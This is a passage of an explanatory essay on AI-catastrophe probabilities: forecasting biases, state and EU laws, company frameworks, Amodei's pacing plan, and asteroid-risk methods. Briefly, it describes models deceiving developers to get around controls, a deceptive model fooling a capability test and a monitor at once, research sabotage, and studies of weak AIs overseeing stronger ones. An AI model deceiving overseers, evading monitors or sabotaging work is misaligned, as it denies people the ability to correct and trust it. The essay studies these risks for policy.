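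The second answer is 600,000 times smaller than the first. With 8 billion people alive, the first implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270.

The percentage format may explain part of the gap. Most people usually see percentages between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2% because smaller percentages feel less natural. The examples could account for the rest, since 1 in 50 looks very large beside a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot separate the two effects. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested separating them by showing one group the rare events as percentages and giving another group the "1 in X" format with everyday examples such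 as the roll of a die.

The institute did not try the second format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in these groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader answered that a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude can shrink a great deal and still matter. If the second format cut the AI experts' 3% a thousandfold, the remaining risk would be about 1 in 33,000, or 240,000 expected deaths, which might still justify precautions, though much cheaper ones.

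Psychologists have known for decades that people give too much weight to a tiny probability once a question draws attention to it, and otherwise ignore it. To remedy this, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed before the tournament that forecasters choose their own cut-off points (for example, the number of deaths they consider less than 0.1% likely), draw diagrams that split a catastrophe into the steps leading to it, and practise on simulated worlds with probabilities below 1%. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of five research aims. About three years after the tournament, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still listed such methods as future work. Until someone tests a method on experts, a figure of 0.1% or 0.01% from any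 panel could change by a large factor if the researchers asked the question differently.

### Who answers, and what they have already read

Who takes part in a survey can bias its results. Narayanan and Kapoor note that believing AI will change the world is a reason to become an AI researcher. Worry about extinction may also draw people into forecasting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports the MIT survey of 272 experts, acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had come to an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the expert medians come from the minority who were persistent enough to finish.

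Superforecasters are also a selected group, because they earned the title on short-range questions, where predicting little change is usually correct. This may make them slow to expect any upheaval, whether or not one is coming.

One tournament result seems to favor the lower estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other participants' forecasts put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People who predict others' forecasts well may understand the arguments better. But most people assume that others think roughly as they do, so someone with an extreme view will tend to guess badly about the group, even if that view is right. Karger and colleagues found that the tournament's strongest believers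 in AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of it.

Published numbers can become anchors, starting points that people adjust too little. Tournaments that reward people for predicting one another's answers make this worse, because the last tournament's published median is an obvious guess. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that later estimates might therefore converge without new evidence. Kauk found a similar convergence among language models. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) of their extinction estimates was 5.5 percentage points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 for later models, although the newer models' estimates were no higher or lower on the whole. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether it still gives the 10% figure. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the estimates are converging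 because the models are repeating published numbers.

Four months of debate changed few minds, as the previous section described, so it corrected little of this. Karger and colleagues think that would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence carefully, but makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed, in a domain where no result would soon prove them wrong. Some participants blamed the format, in which mostly anonymous teammates exchanged written comments and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. But the 2023 debate had far more contact between the two sides and still left them far apart. The final probabilities therefore depend heavily on what participants believed beforehand.

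### Why give a number at all?

Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament before joining the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argued that everyone who discusses policy makes forecasts, and that avoiding numbers only makes those forecasts harder to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asked by how much. They had also written that 15%, which a US official had called optimistic, was about a thousand times too high to be called that, which implies that an optimist's figure would be around 0.015%.

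Hickman thinks numbers let people record how events would change their minds. She imagines one person who puts AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

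The example is more useful than Hickman intended, because the first person's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe following it, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times what this person claimed to believe. If this person had said "extremely unlikely" and then "a bit more worrying", nobody could have caught the mistake.

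Numbers also make it possible to hold people to account. According to the Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, Tetlock believes that high-status experts avoid giving numbers because a wrong forecast can lower their status and a right one does little to raise it. Hickman's best case is the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while news outlets were still publishing confident denials. Russia invaded on February 24. But wars have many precedents, and this question had an answer within weeks. The example shows that probabilities can work better than vague language for events of that kind, and Narayanan and Kapoor never denied this.

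The economist Tim Harford doubts that even an accurate p(doom) would be enough, because a government that believed in a 5% risk would still not know whether to guard against a rogue AI, a terrorist with an AI-designed virus or an automated war. He compares this to planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether customers would want it in mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Hickman partly agrees. She thinks much of these exercises' value to policymakers lies in identifying the warning signs and scenarios to avoid, and that the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less.

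Refusing to use a probability doesn't remove the need to decide either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation to that of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers and which broke apart soon afterwards. The engineers' warnings weren't based on large statistical trials. When a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, people have only rough and disputed judgments to work with. Waiting for a reliable forecast is itself a decision, and *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) calls overlooking this the delay fallacy.

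The unreliability of these estimates also undermines any confidence that restrictions are unnecessary, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim the risk is zero, and they favor policies that would help across a range of estimates. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle about who must persuade whom, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low. Someone could also apply it to companies that impose a danger on everyone else, and so place the burden on AI developers.

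### When forecasts of AI progress came due

Some of the same people also made forecasts that can now be checked. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI performance on benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. On those four, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given an AI gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

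Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, reached a similar conclusion about newer forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

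These misses weaken the low estimates of catastrophe, which rest partly on the expectation of slow progress. The LEAP experts put the risk by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those figures and raises their probability of rapid progress from 25% to 75% would raise their overall risk estimate from 2% to 4%. Certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 5%, because the risk also depends on what powerful AI would do and how people would respond, which no benchmark result has tested. The sceptics in the 2023 debate already expected very capable AI by 2100 and still put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12%.

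The record is also less one-sided than it looks. Many of Todd's examples come from forecasters expecting the faster trend that began in 2024 to fade, so a dozen misses may amount to one mistake. Most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Across all 38 tournament questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between a participant's accuracy and their view of existential risk. Todd's findings are therefore a good reason to distrust a low estimate that depends on slow AI progress, but not to adopt a high estimate from someone because they were right about benchmarks.

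### Do AI forecasters escape these problems?

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. They can answer thousands of questions quickly and cheaply, which should eventually help with the shortage of scored forecasts. It is much less clear whether their skill carries over to rarer and stranger questions.

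Policymakers usually need conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a disaster if a government adopts a licensing law. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement but think the models still trail top superforecasters. A conditional forecast can also mislead about causes. Governments might pass strict laws mainly when AI already looks dangerous. Disasters would then be more common after strict laws even if the laws helped. The institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

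AI forecasters, like human ones, are weak at forecasting AI itself. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Their strong results elsewhere come mostly from questions that had a fair chance of going either way or on which nothing unusual happened. In the tournament, a simple rule that predicted no change outperformed individual humans, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. The same rule would score very well every year until a catastrophe happened.

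Harford sees an advantage in AIRO, the institute's new AI-run risk forecasts, because they also cover smaller disasters, starting at about a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can observe whether those happen, so a few years of results could show whether the models' probabilities for them are about right. The results would show less about how much lower the probability should be for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. The LEAP experts' probability for 2050 is 62% for a serious accident and 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity, and accidents that stay small will not show whether the second figure should be 10% or 0.01%.

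## What part do probabilities play in AI laws and company rules?

None of the main laws on advanced AI makes a duty depend on a stated probability of catastrophe. California, New York and the European Union choose which models to regulate mainly by the computing power used to train them, and they express likelihood only in words such as "foreseeable", "material" and "acceptable". AI companies' rules rely mostly on tests of what a model can do. Percentages hardly ever appear in these laws and company rules, though they do appear in interviews, open letters and campaigns for stricter rules.

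### The two state laws

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

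The duties apply whether or not anyone judges such an incident likely, even to a company that thinks the risk is zero. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that has trained one and has yearly revenue above $500 million. Every such company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

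One duty does depend on a change in risk. Developers must report within 15 days if a model deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The law gives no figure for "materially". A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 is tenfold but leaves the probability tiny, so a developer could argue for or against reporting it.

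In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about what companies must tell investors, the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is "material" depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a California court applied that test to SB 53, a terrible enough harm could make even a slim chance of it material, and the problem of Pascal's mugging would return. But the problem hardly arises under SB 53, because the law's bar for harm is low and a developer has the same duties whether the incident it foresees would kill 60 people or everyone.

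California's law uses a threshold of 50 people, as LEAP does for the smaller AI disaster that its experts thought more likely than not by 2050. The law covers fewer kinds of incident, but it still concerns accidents that many experts expect. Because it also mostly requires companies to write things down and publish them, someone who finds talk of human extinction absurd could support it.

New York's law ended up similar to California's. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute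 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version uses California's test for which models count. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* adds that it applies only to developers above a $500 million threshold.

New York's earlier bill had the strongest wording on likelihood of any of these texts. It required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Read literally, this would exclude a catastrophe with a 5% chance, although lawyers often use the phrase to mean little more than a foreseeable result. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

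Both states leave developers to set the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* lists an explanation of these thresholds among the required contents of each company's published framework. A company could choose a probability as its threshold, but California gives it a reason not to, because large developers there must comply with their own frameworks. A company that promised to keep some risk below one in 10,000 would be legally bound to that figure, and could break that promise much more easily than a promise to keep the risk "low".

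### Europe's test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the language of expected value, because it defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. But its extra duties for models with "systemic risk" currently apply to those that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American figure. That threshold covered every frontier model in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

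*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet those duties under the AI Act. The code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but the duties are mandatory. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

Companies that sign promise something that neither American law requires. Under Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria", determine "whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", and use that determination to decide whether to develop, sell or use the model. The decision to go ahead therefore depends on the level of risk, but the company writes the criteria.

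Under the code's detailed measures, companies must define tiers of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they don't have to give a numerical probability, and a verbal label such as "unlikely" is enough. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template framework based mainly on the code, with separate headings for the decision on acceptable risk and for how soon a model might reach a higher tier.

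| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Level of harm | Words about likelihood | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "foreseeable and material" | Publish a framework and risk assessments; report incidents |
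| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Similar, with a new state oversight office |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | More than 10^25 operations, and the company's signature | "Systemic risk", with no fixed number of deaths | "acceptable", by the company's own criteria | Go ahead only if the company finds the risk acceptable |

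### How company frameworks work

Suppose a company worries that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. To estimate the probability that someone will use the model to kill thousands of people, it would have to judge how many people want to do so, whether they could get the materials, and whether the police would catch them. Companies usually avoid these questions by setting a capability threshold, which describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. They test whether the model has that ability, add the safeguards if it does or comes close, and then have senior staff decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

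OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two such levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of such harm, but it doesn't give a figure for what counts as sufficient.

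Anthropic showed in May 2025 that a company can act under such a policy without settling whether a model is dangerous. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. This reversed the usual burden of proof, since doubt about the model's abilities counted in favor of precaution. Adding the protections was also a small sacrifice compared with not releasing the model. A company that applied the same rule to every imaginable danger could never release anything.

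Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, adds safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a safety case might claim that a model lacks the skill to sabotage its developer's research, and that monitoring would catch it if it tried. Reviewers can challenge each claim separately, which is an advantage over a single overall probability. But they still have to judge how likely both claims are to be wrong together. If the skill test and the monitor each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, both fail one time in 100. If a deceptive model can fool both in the same way, the chance that both fail could be closer to one in ten.

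The conclusions usually describe risk in words rather than numbers. In October 2025 Anthropic called the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its work and so contribute to a later catastrophe "very low". A year later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote of AI in general that risks can never be precisely zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He has also put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. The two statements are compatible if he expects people to make many wrong choices, but readers cannot tell what probability he would count as "very small".

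### What is lost without a number

People may agree on a phrase but have different odds in mind. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped run the estimates office at the CIA, later asked the colleagues who had approved those words what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

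Nobody can add up verbal judgements either. Five companies might each release four powerful models a year, each with a "very low" risk of catastrophe. If "very low" means one in 1,000 and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2% a year, and about 18% over ten years. If it means one in a million, the ten-year chance is about 0.02%. Every company could honestly use the same words in both cases, so a regulator who read only the words could not tell an 18% risk from a 0.02% risk.

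Vague wording also makes a promise to stop hard to test. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. It isn't clear whether a 10% chance of disaster would count as believing otherwise, or whether it would take 50%. Without a figure, or at least a list of findings that would trigger a halt, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has reached the point at which it promised to stop.

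A made-up number would not necessarily be better, because a company with a model to sell could lower its estimate to just under a legal limit. A number is most useful when outsiders can see how it was calculated, including data such as how often a safeguard failed in testing, and can replace the company's assumptions with their own.

### Proposals for numerical limits

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk, or in other ways. A month later, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared the main options in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They use "risk threshold" to mean a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable. One example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the probability of a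 given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

They found risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, and recommended using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will tolerate an added risk of one in 10,000 a year that a model enables a deadly biological attack. If a model with a certain skill and no safeguards would add a risk of one in 100, the safeguards must stop at least 99% of the attacks. The company can then test for the skill and try to break the safeguards, both of which are easier than forecasting an attack. But the 99% requirement depends on the one-in-100 estimate. If the true figure is one in ten, safeguards that stop 99% of attacks leave ten times the permitted risk.

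Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wanted companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and to give risk thresholds a larger role if risk estimates improve. They also thought regulators had more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. The EU code followed part of this advice a year later when it let companies include risk estimates in their tiers. It did not set a limit of its own, whereas nuclear safety regulators use numerical limits.

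In May 2025, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, went further and said he wanted companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before building one. He called this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who had assessed how likely the first atomic bomb was to set off a runaway reaction. Tegmark estimated it at about 90% for a highly advanced AI.

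The supporting research, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark, used four games in which a weaker AI tries to oversee a stronger one. In one, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in computer code, and in another it judges a debate. The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9%. They then calculated how often a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger one, would succeed across a 400-point gap. The calculated success rate was 51.7% in the debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three.

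This shows how the number was derived, which few p(doom) estimates do. But the number measures how often oversight fails in a game where the stronger player is trying to win. A probability of catastrophe also depends on how likely a real AI is to work against its overseers, how large the gap in ability will be, and whether a single failure would be irreversible. The choice of game alone moves the implied failure rate from about 48% to 91%. A legal requirement to calculate a Compton constant would force companies to publish such assumptions, which might be more useful than the final percentage.

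### Where percentages do appear

Campaigners use probabilities mainly to argue that AI deserves governments' attention. An open letter for an international AI treaty, launched in 2023, cited a survey in which about half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. The letter's main proposal was a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train a model. It used the survey figure as a reason to act, but not to calculate what the limit should be.

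A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 works the same way. The institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, considers extinction the likely result of building superintelligence, and its draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Because inspectors can check computing power, governments that disagree about the probability of catastrophe could still verify each other's compliance. That is a good reason to leave probabilities out of the treaty's terms, even if they are the reason governments sign it.

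Official testimony tends to be vaguer. Amodei told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks, but he gave no percentage. The latest diplomatic proposal does not mention likelihood at all. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

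### Amodei's plan and the reaction to it

On November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the AI frontier. He objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. This is a fair objection to quoting p(doom) as if it were fixed, but a weaker reason to leave probabilities out of the rules, since people who can change a risk would want to track its size.

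His outline has five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarized:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
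- A qualified agency would stop models that reached a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Amodei argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. He suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic has begun with 14 days, well short of what he recommends for everyone (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

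In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, calculates how much a 14-day wait for each generation of models would delay the loss of human control over AI. He assumes that six more generations would bring AI beyond human control and that nothing else advances during the waits, which gives a total delay of 84 days. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks six generations may be far too many, which would make the delay even shorter. His calculation doesn't measure how much the waits would reduce the risk. A short wait could lower it by more than its length suggests if evaluators used the time to find and fix a dangerous flaw, but even a long wait would only postpone the danger if they found nothing.

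Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, disputes the premise that careful management can make the risks very small. In Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic needs it to be true to justify building frontier models at all. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He also agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter rules and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. Courts deciding liability can consider how likely a harm was, but only after it has happened, which would be too late if the harm were extinction.

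David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, attacked the plan from the other side. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that large AI companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, while the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

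Amodei certainly has a commercial interest. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf drew the opposite conclusion from Sacks, arguing that an unregulated race would produce the worst outcomes and that companies should not set their own pace. So far, companies largely do set their own pace. In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as voluntary. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement as of early December.

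The plan's limited scope partly answers the charge. Parekh says it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a startup that adapts a small model for hospitals would be exempt. But a startup trying to catch up with Anthropic would face the full burden just as it became a serious rival. How much that matters depends on the risk. If audits and waits cut a 10% chance of catastrophe by even one percentage point, weaker competition would be worth accepting, but if the chance were one in a million, weaker competition would be hard to justify.

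The same is true of the power to block training, where more is at stake. Parekh considers this power close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model that it judged too capable for its safeguards even if no harm was imminent. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Such a process could require the agency to publish its estimate of the risk and the evidence for it, so that a company could challenge the estimate in court. As Parekh summarizes them, the five principles do not include this requirement, although a mistaken probability would harm a developer most when an agency used it to block training.

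## How does asteroid defence act on small probabilities?

Rules for asteroid defence include specific probabilities, which AI rules rarely do. Space agencies have agreed that a 1% chance of an impact triggers an international warning, and that some more expensive steps wait until the chance reaches 10%. Governments use the long-run frequency of impacts to judge how hard to search for asteroids. Once astronomers find an asteroid, they calculate the probability that it will hit Earth on a particular date, and the response depends on that probability.

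### How often asteroids hit Earth

Scientists estimate how often asteroids hit Earth partly by counting craters on the Moon, where they last for billions of years, because craters on Earth wear away. The number of craters on ground of known age gives a rate of past impacts, which scientists adjust for Earth's size and gravity. Satellite sensors record the small rocks that explode in the air. A car-sized rock hits the atmosphere about once a year and a house-sized one every few decades, according to the Western Meteor Group's *Impact Hazard & NEO Flux*. For larger objects, astronomers count the asteroids that telescopes find, estimate how many they have missed, and work out how often such orbits lead to a collision.

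Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, fitted a simple formula to an older estimate that relied largely on lunar craters. It gives the yearly frequency *f* of impacts with an energy of at least *E* megatons of TNT:

*f* = 0.03 × *E*^(−0.8)

The table compares this formula with rounded estimates that the US National Research Council published in 2010. The energies assume a rocky asteroid with a density of 2.6 grams per cubic centimetre and a speed of 20 kilometres per second.

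| Diameter | Energy (megatons) | Frequency by the formula | Research Council's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 8 | 0.6% a year (once in 180 years) | 0.05% a year (once in 2,000 years) |
| 140 m | 180 | 0.05% a year (once in 2,100 years) | 0.003% a year (once in 30,000 years) |
| 1 km | 65,000 | 0.0004% a year (once in 240,000 years) | 0.00014% a year (once in 700,000 years) |
| 10 km | 65 million | 0.0000017% a year (once in 59 million years) | 0.000001% a year (once in 100 million years) |

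For the two smaller sizes, the estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The meteor scientist Peter Brown and colleagues estimated in 2002 that an explosion of 10 megatons or more happens about once every 1,000 years, but thought the true interval could be from 400 to 1,800 years. So the baseline is uncertain by a factor of several even for this hazard, which has a physical record.

For large asteroids, searching the sky has by itself lowered the estimated risk of an impact below the long-run frequency. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and none is known to be on course to hit Earth in the next century. If they have found 95%, the chance that an undiscovered one will hit Earth is a twentieth of the long-run figure, or about one in 14 million a year.

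### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it had passed Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. Astronomers calculated an orbit, but a few days of observations fit many slightly different orbits. Those orbits would put the asteroid at points spread over millions of kilometres on December 22, 2032. The impact probability is the share of those orbits that hit Earth, with more weight given to the orbits that fit the observations best.

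If the spread lies along a line and follows a bell curve, the probability is roughly:

probability = *w* / (*σ*√(2π)) × exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

Here *d* is the best estimate of how far the asteroid will pass from Earth, *σ* is the standard deviation of that estimate, and *w* is the width of the target. For this asteroid, *w* is about 16,800 km, which is wider than Earth itself (about 12,750 km) because Earth's gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise just miss. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published margins of three standard deviations, so *σ* is a third of each margin.

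| Date in 2025 | Best estimate of distance (km) | Margin (km) | Probability by the formula | Published probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 6 | 2,552,000 | ± 9,620,000 | 0.15% | 0.14% |
| January 27 | 6,800 | ± 1,605,000 | 1.25% | 1.2% |
| February 18 | 123,000 | ± 458,000 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| February 23 | 268,000 | ± 207,000 | 0.005% | 0.004% |

The probability rose at first because the margin shrank while Earth was still inside it, so Earth covered a larger share of the possible positions. By February 23, Earth was outside the margin and the probability had fallen sharply. For an asteroid that was going to hit, the probability would have risen in much the same way until mid-February, then kept climbing toward 100%.

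The estimate crossed 1% on January 27. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, issued its first formal warning. IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) gave a probability of 1.3%, a size of 40 to 90 metres, and a blast that could cause damage up to 50 km from the impact site. IAWN said the probability might rise to a couple of tens of percent by April but would more likely fall back below 1%. This forecast was sensible because, if astronomers' probabilities are sound, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach 1% will miss. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) withdrew the warning on February 24, after the probability had fallen from one in 32 to one in 26,000 in five days.

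Astronomers still gave 2024 YR4 about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032, which could throw out debris that endangers satellites. They expected to lose sight of the asteroid until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope observed it on February 18 and 26, 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* reports that it will pass 22,900 ± 800 km from the Moon's centre. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* confirms the safe pass.

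### Turning a probability into a level of concern

Astronomers use the Torino scale to explain impact predictions to the public. It combines the probability of a collision with the damage it would do.

| Level | Situation | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to matter | None |
| 1 | A routine discovery with an extremely unlikely collision | No public concern |
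| 2 | A somewhat close pass, with a collision still very unlikely | Attention from astronomers |
| 3 and 4 | At least a 1% chance of local (3) or regional (4) destruction | Attention from officials and the public if less than ten years away |
| 5 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation | Possible government planning if less than ten years away |
| 6 | A serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe | Possible government planning if less than thirty years away |
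| 7 | A very close pass by a large object this century, with an uncertain threat of global catastrophe | International planning |
| 8 to 10 | A certain collision with local, regional or global effects | None specified |

Under NASA's *Torino Scale*, a larger threat can justify earlier planning. Governments may start thirty years before a possible global catastrophe but only ten years before a regional one. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the scale. Only Apophis, which briefly reached level 4 in 2004, has rated higher.

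Specialists needed something finer. Chesley and colleagues objected that the Torino level is the same whether an impact is 90 days or 90 years away, and that two nearly identical cases can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. They proposed the Palermo scale, which compares the predicted impact with the chance that some other asteroid at least as powerful will hit first:

*PS* = log₁₀(*P* / (*f* × *T*))

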